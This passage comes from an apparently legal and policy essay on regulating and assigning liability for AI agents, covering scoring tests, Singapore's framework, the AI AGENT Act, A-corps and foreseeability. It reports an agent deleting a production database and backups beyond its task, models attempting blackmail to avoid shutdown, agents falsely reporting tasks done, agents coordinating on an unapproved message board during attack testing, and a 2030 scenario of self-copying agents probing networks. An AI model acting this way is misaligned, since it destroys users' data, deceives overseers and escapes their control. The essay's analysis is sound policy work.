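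Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a test with cutoffs. Evaluators would give a system planning exercises, jobs that need several tools, and tasks that they interrupt partway through. They would then score it from 0 to 4 on five dimensions. Purpose (*P*) is whether it sticks to an objective, foresight (*F*) is whether it anticipates consequences, and volition (*V*) is whether it starts things that the prompt didn't ask for. Temporal commitment (*T*) is whether it persists over time, and coherence (*C*) is whether its steps fit its goal. The overall score is the average:

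(*P* + *F* + *V* + *T* + *C*) / 5

A system is at level 0 if it averages below 1.0. Levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 start at 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. Systems at higher levels would need closer supervision, fewer tools or more frequent testing. Chiappetta and Mahari think developers shouldn't let systems reach the top level by default.

Suppose evaluators gave Dana's assistant 4 for purpose, 1 for foresight, 3 for volition, 4 for temporal commitment and 3 for coherence. The average would be 3.0, which is level 3. If she removed the timer and the memory file, volition might fall to 2 and temporal commitment to 1, which would lower the average to 2.2, or level 2. The paper's title means that people choose the parts that make a system persistent, so they can also choose to leave them out.

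Averaging the scores can give a system that can't foresee harm less supervision than one that can. If the original assistant had no foresight, its score would fall from 3.0 to 2.8 and it would drop to level 2. Chiappetta and Mahari partly address this by suggesting limits for particular combinations, such as shorter tasks for a system with high persistence and low foresight. These limits look more useful than the average.

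They report no results from real systems. Their one example is an imaginary contract-drafting tool. They estimate its score at 3.0 and would have a lawyer approve the key clauses it drafts. They acknowledge that human raters may disagree and that a system might show more organized intent in a test than in use. If a high score brought more regulation, developers would instead be tempted to build systems that look passive in the test.

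### Singapore's framework

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published guidance for AI agents that doesn't rely on a score. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* acknowledges that there is no consensus on what defines an agent. It instead describes a common pattern in which agents plan and act with some independence, over several steps, toward a goal that a user has set.

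The framework separates what an agent can do (its action-space) from how much it decides for itself (its autonomy). Action-space depends mainly on the agent's tools and permissions, while autonomy depends on its instructions and on how closely people supervise it. A coding agent that can read every file but change none may have a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. The agent at PocketOS had a lot of autonomy and a large action-space.

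Organizations should take more care as either one grows, and when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse. The framework recommends giving an agent only the tools it needs and requiring a person's approval for payments and permanent deletions. It also warns that people who approve requests all day may stop reading them, so organizations should check that the approvals still work.

IMDA revised the framework in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and added an example from Dayos, a business software firm. Dayos uses an agent to handle requests to its IT department. The company rated each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, it finds the fault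 and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and updates to live systems.

This account comes from Dayos and includes no figures on accidents. It still shows that agency alone is a poor guide to how much care an organization needs to take, because the same agent operates under three different sets of limits. But sorting requests in advance only works if the agent stays within the request. PocketOS had assigned a routine task, and the agent added the deletion. Limiting the agent's permissions would have helped more than classifying the task in advance.

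Singapore's framework says that organizations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* reports that compliance is voluntary but that organizations are still legally accountable for their agents. The framework therefore helps a deployer to be careful and might help a court decide what counts as careful, but other law determines who pays.

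### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act would make some duties compulsory in the United States. Its main aim is to protect competition by stopping large online platforms from shutting out other companies' agents. In return for access, the agents would have to meet certain standards. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft on June 29, 2026, and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on July 21. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee.

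The discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) covers a "custodial user agent", a software agent that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large platform on their behalf. The authorization must be documented, limited in scope and revocable. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

Anyone who operates or offers such an agent would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a platform's interface. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves. It would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, so an agent might apparently work for months before anyone checked it. The FTC could also remove a provider from the register for breaking the rules.

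The agent would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, avoid foreseeable harm to the user, and keep real-time records of what it did for her. It could not pass its authority to another company's AI without her specific permission, and that AI would then have the same duties. No contract could waive these rules.

The draft addresses these duties to the software. Because software can't pay a fine, the draft also requires the provider to take reasonable measures to make the agent comply, and attributes a pattern of violations to the provider. In setting a fine, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation.

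These duties mostly protect the user. Davis Wright Tremaine imagines someone who asks an agent to book a good hotel in New York and gets a much more expensive one than she expected. She could complain that the booking went against her reasonable expectations, although the draft bill doesn't specify who would bear the cost. Someone on the other side of a transaction gets less protection. If Dana's assistant had recovered the $180 twice through a large platform, the draft bill would let her see the agent's records but would not give the shop the same right. Dana could also have told the agent to delete the records.

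The system the bill depends on also doesn't exist yet. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* suggests this is probably why Warner began with a discussion draft.

### Counting AI agents

The rules in Singapore and in Warner's bill rely on people to control agents. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that this won't be enough and that the law will also need to influence the agents directly, which first requires telling them apart.

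A story set in 2030 illustrates the problem. A man accepts an AI app's offer to speed up his home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out small open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his connection has been running through a defense contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the route.

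The agents in the story are hard to count. Counting models would treat the first agent and its copies as one, even if they had different tasks and memories. Counting copies gives eighteen, even if they all pursued the same goal. Neither method works well when two companies' models collaborate closely. People are easy to count because each has one body, but an AI's goals may not belong to any single model, copy or computer.

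Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects each action to a person or company, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity picks out an agent as a lasting unit with its own consistent goals. Thin identity would be enough if making people liable could prevent all the harm worth preventing.

Arbel and colleagues don't think that holding people liable can control AI agents by itself, because agents make many decisions that no person reviews. Even a deployer who would lose everything in a lawsuit can't supervise every step. An agent's goals also come from a mix of training, instructions and memories that nobody fully controls. The law handles a similar problem with employees by holding the employer liable for a theft and also punishing the employee who stole. Arbel and colleagues want to give AI agents their own incentive to behave well,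 whether or not they are conscious. A penalty could do this if it fell on the right agent and set back whatever that agent was trying to achieve.

Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued. The human owner would give an AI manager a digital certificate, and the manager could pass limited powers to other AIs. Anything done with the certificate would count as the A-corp's act, so a victim could trace it to the owner. Owners could be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

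A court also wouldn't need to count the AIs inside an A-corp. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost anything, and the A-corp would own both. A manager that gave its certificate to an AI with different goals might lose everything, so it would have a reason to share power only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with consistent goals, so the law could deter them. But an A-corp with few assets would have as little reason to be careful as a deployer who can't pay, unless the law required minimum capital or insurance.

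The theory also assumes that agents will look after their resources. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid a shutdown, which suggests that some models respond to threats under the right conditions but doesn't show that they would respond to a fine. In *Agents of Chaos*, Ash destroyed its own access to email to protect a stranger's made-up secret, which an agent guarding its resources would not do. Newer agents may be more consistent, but nobody has tested the prediction that A-corps would organize themselves in this way.

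Accidents also pose a difficulty. A certificate is useful for signing a contract or moving money, because the other side can refuse to deal with an agent that doesn't have one. But an agent doesn't need a certificate to publish an insulting blog post or break into a network. According to Arbel and colleagues, an A-corp has legally acted only if someone used its certificate. The harm in their story might therefore not count as any A-corp's act, unless the law also required networks and websites to turn away agents without certificates.

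### Whether personhood would protect companies

The usual objection to legal personhood for AI is that companies would hide behind it. In *Of, For, and by the People*, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) warned that it would be hard to hold artificial persons accountable, and that people might use them to avoid their own obligations. The Future of Life Institute also opposes AI personhood and wants the law to treat AI as a product.

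The danger is that a company could choose how much money to put at risk. Suppose its agent causes a $500,000 loss. If the company were vicariously liable, it would owe the whole amount even if it had been careful. If the agent were a separate legal person with $20,000, and the company answered only for its own carelessness, a careful company would owe nothing and the victim would recover at most $20,000.

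Arbel and colleagues can reply that A-corps must have identifiable human owners, who could still be liable. This is better than a system in which only the AI is liable, and it would help in a case like MJ Rathbun's, where nobody could find the deployer. But if owners are liable only when they could reasonably have prevented the harm, victims would do worse than under vicarious liability. The objection is much weaker if the A-corp's liability adds to the owner's existing liability instead of replacing it.

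Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that Idaho and Utah have barred AI personhood by statute. It is unclear whether those laws would also rule out an A-corp, because the legal person would be the company and not the AI running it.

### Agency as evidence about people

Mukherjee and Chang take agency seriously without giving the AI any legal status. They compare the present situation to Roman law, under which an enslaved person could run a business but was not a legal person. The law recognized what the enslaved person did to decide what the master owed. A master who had ordered a transaction owed the whole debt, but otherwise he might owe only up to the value of the fund he had let the enslaved person manage.

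Their proposal, operational agency, would have courts examine three features of an AI system after something goes wrong:

| Feature of the system | What it stands in for |
|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent |
| Predictive processing, or how it anticipates results | Foresight |
| Safety architecture | The standard of care |

A court would then draw a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems involved affected one another, and use it to divide the blame among the people and companies. Mukherjee and Chang apply the method to five kinds of dispute, including a self-driving car accident and price-fixing by algorithms.

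Some of these features are better evidence than others. People choose a system's safety architecture, so a missing safeguard reveals a lot about them. At PocketOS, a graph would trace the deletion to Railway's interface, which did not require confirmation, and to the token that PocketOS had left in a file. Goal-directedness is a less reliable guide to intent, because when nobody designed the goal, the system's pursuit of it may reveal very little about what any person intended. In one of Mukherjee and Chang's examples, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and it creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The copying was goal-directed, but the user only wanted a report.

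Operational agency avoids some of the trouble with thresholds. A court could apply it to a system with any level of agency, without deciding whether the system was legally an agent. But it only supplies evidence, so the victim still needs an existing legal claim against somebody.

### Four systems, tested against the definitions

Whether the other proposals suit composite systems depends on what their definitions cover. They work best for a finished product. If a company sells a refund agent under its own brand, and the agent plans over several steps toward a user's goal, Singapore's framework applies and the company is the obvious party to follow it. Under Warner's draft, the company would be the provider, but only when customers authorized the agent to deal with a large platform, and Dana's online shop may be too small to count as one. The company could also run Chiappetta and Mahari's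 test before each release and own an A-corp.

A self-hosted system is less straightforward. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) applies Singapore's framework to the scaffold that MJ Rathbun used. By late April, a public database had listed more than 400 security vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, including over 100 rated high and over 10 critical. IMDA advises people to restrict what OpenClaw can reach and not to leave it unsupervised for long, and says that accepting the risks should be a deliberate decision, not the result of overlooked default settings. Dana's timer is a good example of such a setting. But the framework is for organizations, which have managers and security teams to carry out its advice. Dana has neither and may never hear of the framework.

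Warner's draft expressly covers people like Dana. A user who runs an agent for herself is its provider, so she would have to register with the FTC. The provider's duties protect the agent's user, so Dana would owe them to herself, including the duty to hand over records on request. The FTC could take action against her, but that wouldn't do much for the shop. She might also avoid the rules by letting the agent use her own browser, an arrangement that Davis Wright Tremaine says the bill doesn't address. Nothing would make her take Chiappetta and Mahari's test, and an A-corp would identify her only if she set one up. MJ Rathbun's deployer wanted to stay anonymous, and so would have had good reason not to set one up.

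When separate runs begin to coordinate, accountability depends heavily on who owns them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a METR investigation found that OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. OpenAI deployed all of those agents, so it would be accountable for the group. Singapore's revised framework covers multi-agent systems and warns that agents may coordinate without instructions to do so. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also describes pricing agents from different companies that watch one another's prices and settle on higher ones. Each company is then accountable for its own agent, but nobody is accountable for the group.

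Warner's draft wouldn't cover OpenAI's agents, because no user had authorized them to deal with a platform. It also wouldn't treat a group of authorized agents as one agent unless one of them had passed its authority to another. Chiappetta and Mahari's formula could score a group, but they don't say how to combine the scores of separate runs or who should think to test them together. A-corps would help only if the runs used certificates, and agents on an unapproved message board would have no reason to use them.

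The hardest case is a chain of services, none of which is sold as an agent. Suppose Dana subscribes to a calendar, a spreadsheet, a text generator and a mail connector, each from a different company. Every morning the calendar triggers the chain. The text generator reads the spreadsheet's list of unpaid refunds and writes the next message, the connector sends it, and any reply goes back into the spreadsheet.

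In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) proposes that an agent must, at minimum, have a lasting effect on its surroundings, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep track of the state of things between interactions. The text generator remembers nothing, the spreadsheet does nothing by itself, and the calendar and the connector don't plan. But the chain as a whole arguably meets all three requirements, so whether a regulator finds an agent depends on whether it looks at the parts or at the whole.

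Singapore's description is broad enough to include the whole chain, and so is Chiappetta and Mahari's test. In practice, neither would have much effect if Dana didn't realize she had an agent to supervise. Warner's draft probably wouldn't apply, because Dana never expressly authorized an agent. For the same reason, she is unlikely to have set up an A-corp.

| System | Singapore's framework | AI AGENT Act draft | Intentionality test | A-corp |
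|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branded refund agent | Covers it | Covers it on large platforms | Covers it | Covers it if the company sets one up |
| Self-hosted OpenClaw | Covers it, but with no organization to carry out the duties | Covers it on large platforms, but the user owes the duties to herself | Covers it, but nobody has to run the test | Misses it unless the user sets one up |
| Separate runs that coordinate | Covers them; with several owners, nobody answers for the group | Misses the group | Could cover the group, but nobody has to test it | Misses them unless they use a certificate |
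| Chain with no part called an agent | Probably covers it, but the deployer may not know | Probably misses it | Covers it, but nobody has to run the test | Misses it |

The table shows two kinds of failure. In some cases the rule doesn't cover the system, and a legislature can fix that with a broader definition, for example by dropping the requirement that a user expressly authorized an agent. In other cases the rule covers the system, but there is nobody suitable to carry out the duty. A broader definition doesn't help with that and may make the problem worse, because it adds more systems without adding anyone to supervise them. The legislature has to name someone, perhaps the company that supplied the scaffold or the one that shipped a timer turned on by default, and it is then relying on one of the earlier views about assemblers, developers or deployers.

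### Whether "agent" is too loose a word

Researchers have disagreed about the word "agent" for decades. Bent notes that a 1999 textbook already said it had no universally accepted definition. More recently, one paper at an AI conference used it for language models working together on medical decisions, while another at the same conference used it for software that learned to play games such as hide and seek. Bent worries that policymakers will copy whichever definition they happen to find.

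A legislature can reply that it doesn't need researchers to agree on a definition. Statutes define words for their own purposes, and courts have long worked with "reasonable care" without defining it precisely. This answer works well for guidance like Singapore's, where a borderline case only means that an organization takes more care than it needed to. It is less convincing when the definition decides who must register or who has committed a crime, since people need to know in advance whether the law applies to them.

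A legislature could also avoid the word and list the powers that matter. For instance, it could require a spending limit on any software that can make payments without a person's approval. Dana could tell whether her assistant had that power much more easily than she could rate its foresight from 0 to 4. The list would need regular updates and might miss a new kind of harm.

### Simple automation

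A loose definition could also cover programs that hardly anyone would call agents. *AI AGENT Act*, a summary of the bill from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes an AI agent as a system that can perceive its surroundings and make decisions toward a goal with minimal oversight, whether it acts autonomously or follows preset rules. A thermostat does most of this, although it doesn't have functional agency.

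Warner's supporters can answer that this is only a summary, and that the bill applies only to agents acting for users on large platforms. That limit excludes the thermostat but may not exclude a ten-line program that orders cat food every month. The discussion draft doesn't define "software-based agent" any further, so the program's owner might have to register with the FTC if she wanted it to use the platform's interface.

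Bent's requirements would exclude the program because it doesn't plan. Singapore's framework acknowledges that some agents follow fixed rules, but concentrates on those that use generative AI. Exempting programs that follow fixed rules seems sensible when only cat food is at stake, but it is riskier when they control a lot of money, since trading software can cause a crash without a language model. It would make more sense to base exemptions on how little damage a program can do than on how simple it is.

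### Splitting a system to stay below the line

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Suppose a refund agent scores 15 points out of 20 on Chiappetta and Mahari's test, which puts it at level 3. Its maker divides it into a planner and a reminder service and sells them separately. The planner isn't persistent and scores 10, which is level 2. The reminder service is persistent but does little else, so it scores 7, which is level 1. Customers who connect the two get the original agent back, but neither product reaches level 3.

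The usual reply is to assess the parts together. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and breaking up a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. A regulator could likewise test the planner and the reminder service as one system if the company designed them to work together or advertised them as a pair. Warner's draft offers a narrower protection, under which an agent's duties follow any authority it passes to another company's AI. That rule wouldn't stop a company from splitting up an agent's planning and memory, since neither part would have to give the other any authority.

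Adding the parts together is reasonable when one company has split up its own product, because that company can test the whole and answer for it. This approach is much harder to apply to Dana's chain of services, because the four companies built separate products for ordinary reasons and only she knows that they are connected.

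## Whether anyone could have foreseen the behavior

The four companies behind Dana's chain of services could all say they didn't know what she had built. Whether that excuses them depends partly on the kind of liability. Negligence covers only harm that a careful person would have foreseen. Under strict liability, failing to foresee the harm is a weaker excuse. An expert quoted in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* favors strict liability for AI and makes the familiar comparison with a tiger's owner.

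Foreseeability still matters a little under strict liability, because an activity counts as abnormally dangerous only if its serious risk is foreseeable. But the court considers the foreseeable risk of the activity as a whole. A developer under strict liability couldn't defend itself by showing that its agent's plan was new, just as a tiger's owner can't defend himself by showing that the tiger escaped in a way nobody had thought of.

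Most lawsuits against AI companies over rogue agents would probably rely on negligence, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The companies will therefore have good reason to argue that nobody could have foreseen the behavior.

### What has to be foreseeable

Under section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Physical and Emotional Harm*, the modern American rule, which Open Casebook reproduces, people are liable only for harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". The general kind of harm must be foreseeable, though not the exact sequence of events. Suppose a company carelessly lets an agent delete customer records without anyone's approval. The company is liable if the agent deletes the wrong records, even by a strange route, because that is the obvious risk. If the agent's computer overheats and starts a fire, the missing approval step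 doesn't make the company liable, because the step was never meant to prevent fires.

Section 34, quoted by Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), applies the same limit when a force of nature or someone's independent act also helps cause the harm. Lawyers call an act that breaks the chain of causation a superseding cause. An unforeseeable act may qualify, but a foreseeable one usually doesn't, even if it is a crime. The Colorado Judicial Branch (2024) describes a case in which a Colorado appeals court reasoned this way about someone who was hurt while rescuing another person.

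*The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) reports a suggestion by some writers that an AI system's own behavior could be a superseding cause, because a machine that learns is so unpredictable. The suggestion is weak when applied to agents, because people use them for their ability to find their own way around obstacles. If the risk of using an agent is that it may choose a harmful way, a harmful choice is an example of that risk and doesn't interrupt the chain of causation. Herbosch accepts that developers and deployers can't entirely foresee what an agent will do, but employers can't entirely foresee what their employees will do either.

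Whether anyone could have foreseen the harm depends largely on how a court describes it. At PocketOS, an agent found a token for web domains in an unrelated file and used it to delete a volume and its backups. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen that sequence of events, but everybody could have foreseen it if the court describes it only as "a software failure". Abungu (2026) argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that developers shouldn't escape liability just because the specific path to the harm was new or obscure. Under this proposal, courts would use broad categories that favor victims to decide whether a company owed them a duty. They would look closely at the facts only when deciding whether the company had been careless and whether its carelessness was a close enough cause of the harm.

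A sensible description of the risk is detailed enough that the company could have used it to choose precautions. "Software may fail" is too general for that, but a company that had considered that "an agent that can delete data may delete the wrong data" could have set up backups and an approval step.

Foreseeing a harm also doesn't make a company negligent if no reasonable precaution would have prevented it. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk agents pose to others. It may well not be, but a company that argues that reasonable care couldn't have eliminated the risk has usually admitted that it knew of the risk.

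### Whether people should have expected tools to become agents

Model companies could have foreseen long ago that people would turn their products into agents. In 2016, the pseudonymous writer Gwern criticized Holden Karnofsky's proposal to keep AI safe by using it only as a tool, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some purpose and shows the result to a person. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. A scaffold adds that last step when it sends Dana's email without showing it to her first.

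Gwern expected people to add that step for two reasons. The first is economic. If Dana spends half her email time copying and sending, a model that writes instantly can at most double her speed, and any further gain has to come from removing her from the process. She also wants the refund more than good advice about refunds. The second is that agents should be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, when to look something up, and how long to work on a problem. Gwern adds that an agent can limit itself to answering questions, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

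Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, instead described advanced AI as many bounded services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Gwern summarizes Drexler's view as a prediction that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agents. Drexler still took agents seriously, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of concerns about them is "assumed, not debated".

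In the spring of 2023, a free program called AutoGPT showed how easily a language model could be made to pursue a goal. A user typed in the goal, and the program ran OpenAI's model GPT-4 in a loop to pursue it. It often repeated steps without making progress, but it quickly became one of the most popular projects on GitHub. Since then, any company selling access to a capable model should have expected customers to run it in a loop and give it memory and tools.

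This doesn't settle the question for every supplier. Gwern's argument is about people who want an agent, and it doesn't predict what the agent will do. Drexler's picture also fits part of Dana's situation quite well, because her calendar and spreadsheet are bounded services. The calendar company could reasonably expect its product to remain a calendar.

### Known ways for agents to fail

In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues published what *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the first large-scale study of failures in teams of language models. They examined more than 1,600 records of teams using seven popular frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings: faulty system design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results. One type, repeating a completed step, is roughly what happened with Dana's forty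 reminders.

Their expert raters agreed closely on how to classify failures, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was lower in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), where three independent raters reached 0.62 when choosing the main category from four derived from the same taxonomy. The categories are therefore useful, but two competent people can still disagree about what went wrong.

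The list is also incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares it with a longer taxonomy of 65 types, based partly on problems that developers reported on GitHub. About 63% of the GitHub problems belonged to types with no counterpart among the original 14. Cemri and colleagues also studied only agents that shared a workspace and a coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes further failures that arise only when agents work for different people and keep information from one another, as Dana's assistant and the shop's agent would.

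A company can use a taxonomy to learn what to look for, which is often enough to make a kind of harm foreseeable. The taxonomy is much less useful for predicting what a particular system will do. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a developer can't tell from a system's design alone which of the 14 failures it is most likely to have.

### When the whole differs from its parts

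A supplier's best excuse is that it tested its own part and the trouble came only from the combination. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) presents a test for whether a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals. In the main experiment, ten agents running on GPT-4.1 each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all the agents react the same way, the total swings above and below the target, so they do better if some change their guesses more than others.

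Riedl looked for *synergy*, which is information that several parts provide together but not separately. For example, if a hallway light has a switch at each end, the position of one switch doesn't tell you whether the light is on, but the positions of both do. One of the tests was:

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

*V* is the group's error, *X*ₖ is the guess of agent *k* (measured from an equal share of the target), and *I* is the amount of information one quantity gives about another. If *S* is positive, the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the individual guesses do when the information from each is added up.

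Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules, the second also gave each agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. After corrections for bias, *S* was typically above zero with all three prompts. Only about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the usual 5% level, so the evidence comes from pooling them. Riedl also measured how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. This measure was clearly above zero only with the third prompt.

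A short instruction changed how the group coordinated, and nobody could have observed that by testing one agent alone. But the agents had developed a pattern of guesses rather than a new goal, and the three prompts led to similar success rates. The result shows that coordination can arise without communication, but not that harmful coordination is likely. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that anyone claiming emergence should support it with measures like Riedl's. Courts could reasonably ask for the same kind of evidence from a company that blames an accident on "emergent behavior".

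Two experiments from 2026 tested situations closer to real harm. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model across 12 tasks. Ten of the tasks were consulting proposals based on cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. On the consulting tasks, their ethics scores were 0.48 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, which explained some of the gap, but most of it remained after the researchers excluded refusals. Agents with narrow jobs tended to ignore ethical questions, and some stopped emailing colleagues who raised them.

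With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared on the consulting tasks and on a task about deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but not on a task about recommending news. The researchers found no consistent gap with OpenAI's models.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then repeated the sepsis and news tasks with other models. In the sepsis task, a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers had to write a program that would catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both requirements was impossible. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower on average than the single agent's, so they missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients in the test set. The gap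 was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6.

Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on the news task, at three points. So a company could have tested the model alone, or even tested a team on a different task, and still have been badly wrong about how a team would handle sepsis.

In both studies, researchers built the teams from copies of one model, not from parts made by several suppliers. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that no study of this kind has shown that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Some of the bad behavior may already have been present in the model, and working in a team may only have made it more common.

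*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may be able to do a forbidden thing together even if neither can do it alone, so testing each agent separately is not enough. For example, one agent might be able to read a bank password, while another can log in to the bank but has no password. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result by treating a group of agents as one bigger agent. But neither proof shows that the danger is hard to see. In the password example, anyone who knew what both agents could do would notice the problem.

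The experiments support the same conclusion. Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each setup about 30 times, and the sepsis gap with Mythos Preview was obvious. They also found a fairly reliable remedy: having the manager write a safety document and putting one agent in charge of the whole system's safety. A company selling such a team could have run the same tests. This evidence helps a supplier that had only its own part to test, but it counts against an assembler that had the whole system and didn't test it.

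### Who could have foreseen the four incidents

None of the four incidents caused physical injury, which already makes a negligence claim harder. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes extending the duty of care to economic and emotional harm when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. A court could do this and then apply the usual test of foreseeability.

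MJ Rathbun's deployer probably couldn't claim that the agent's attack on Shambaugh was unforeseeable. The agent had combative instructions and the deployer let it publish without review, so an attack on somebody was foreseeable, even if the deployer couldn't have guessed the victim. If the agent wrote the worst of its own instructions, that probably wouldn't break the chain of causation, because OpenClaw's default file contained an invitation for the agent to make changes. OpenClaw's developers and the model companies could also have expected some agents to publish abuse, but the deployer kept switching models, which made this case harder for any of the model companies to foresee.

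All four companies could have foreseen the loss of customer data at PocketOS, though for different reasons. PocketOS carelessly left a powerful token in a file, where a thief, an employee or an agent might find and use it. Railway had promoted a connection for AI agents the day before, so it had reason to expect that an agent would send it commands. Cursor had acknowledged months earlier that its agent could act without approval when it wasn't supposed to. The case against Anthropic is less direct, because it could foresee that its model would sometimes take drastic steps, but not that this customer's backups would disappear with the database.

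OpenAI's case looks easier. It was testing agents' ability to attack computer systems, so an attack on somebody else's system was the most obvious danger. OpenAI may not have expected the agents to coordinate, but that concerns how the harm happened, and a single agent that broke into Hugging Face would have caused the same kind of harm. OpenAI would have a better argument if it had kept the agents in an environment experts considered secure, because it could then say it had foreseen the danger and taken reasonable care.

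The researchers had given the agents real tools to see how they would fail, so some damage was foreseeable. The stranger who persuaded Ash to reset its email did intervene, but the study had invited people to do exactly that. Outside a laboratory, a company that lets the public talk to its agent should also expect some people to try to manipulate it.

Dana has a better excuse than any of these deployers, because she didn't know she was running an agent when the first reminders went out. A company that supplied her scaffold with the timer already turned on wouldn't have that excuse.

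### Whether one incident gives warning of the next

Under traditional American law, the owner of a dog, unlike the owner of a tiger, was strictly liable for a bite only if he had reason to know that the animal was dangerous, which often meant that it had bitten someone before. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, suggests that courts similarly consider what each party knew about an AI system's tendencies, but to judge how responsibly that party had acted.

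Under this approach, published incidents matter a lot. After February 2026, a company that let an agent publish without review had a prominent example of what could go wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also repeats the finding from *Agents of Chaos* that agents sometimes reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. Anthropic researchers helped write both of the 2026 studies comparing teams with single agents, so Anthropic would have trouble claiming it didn't know its models could behave worse in teams.

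But a rule based on what each party actually knew would reward companies for not looking for risks. Negligence law avoids this by also counting what a reasonable person in the same position would have known. That standard is fair to Dana too, since an ordinary user has no reason to read surveys of AI research.

An incident shows that something can happen, but not how often. A company deciding whether to pay for an approval step needs to know whether the chance of a disaster is 1% or 0.1%, and it can't learn that from a famous accident.

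Experience with one model may not apply to the next. A company that read about the tiny sepsis gap with Opus 4.5 in April might have felt safe, but the gap with Opus 4.6 was about 35 points in the November study. The teams in the two studies were organized somewhat differently, so the model may not be the only reason for the difference. Even so, it is risky to rely on old results after changing either the model or the team.

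### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from asking experts to predict a composite system's behavior before anyone assembles it. Researchers could give them the test results for each part and a plan of how the parts would fit together, then have them record which kinds of harm they expect and how likely each one is. The researchers would then run the finished system many times and compare the results with the predictions. If experts could regularly predict the kind of harm, a company would find it hard to call such harm unforeseeable.

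*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) gives two conditions under which tests of the separate parts should predict how the whole system behaves. Each part must behave in the finished system much as it did in its own tests, and the testers must know how the parts affect one another. A fixed chain like Dana's might meet both conditions, but they are much harder to meet when agents decide while running whom to contact and what to share.

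Researchers also disagree about which information would help most. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that how models are connected matters more than the models themselves. But Shen and colleagues sampled 90 team structures and found that structure made little difference to the gap they measured, while changing the model sometimes removed it. The two studies looked at different failures, so they could both be right, but a forecaster wouldn't know whether to examine the models or their connections first.

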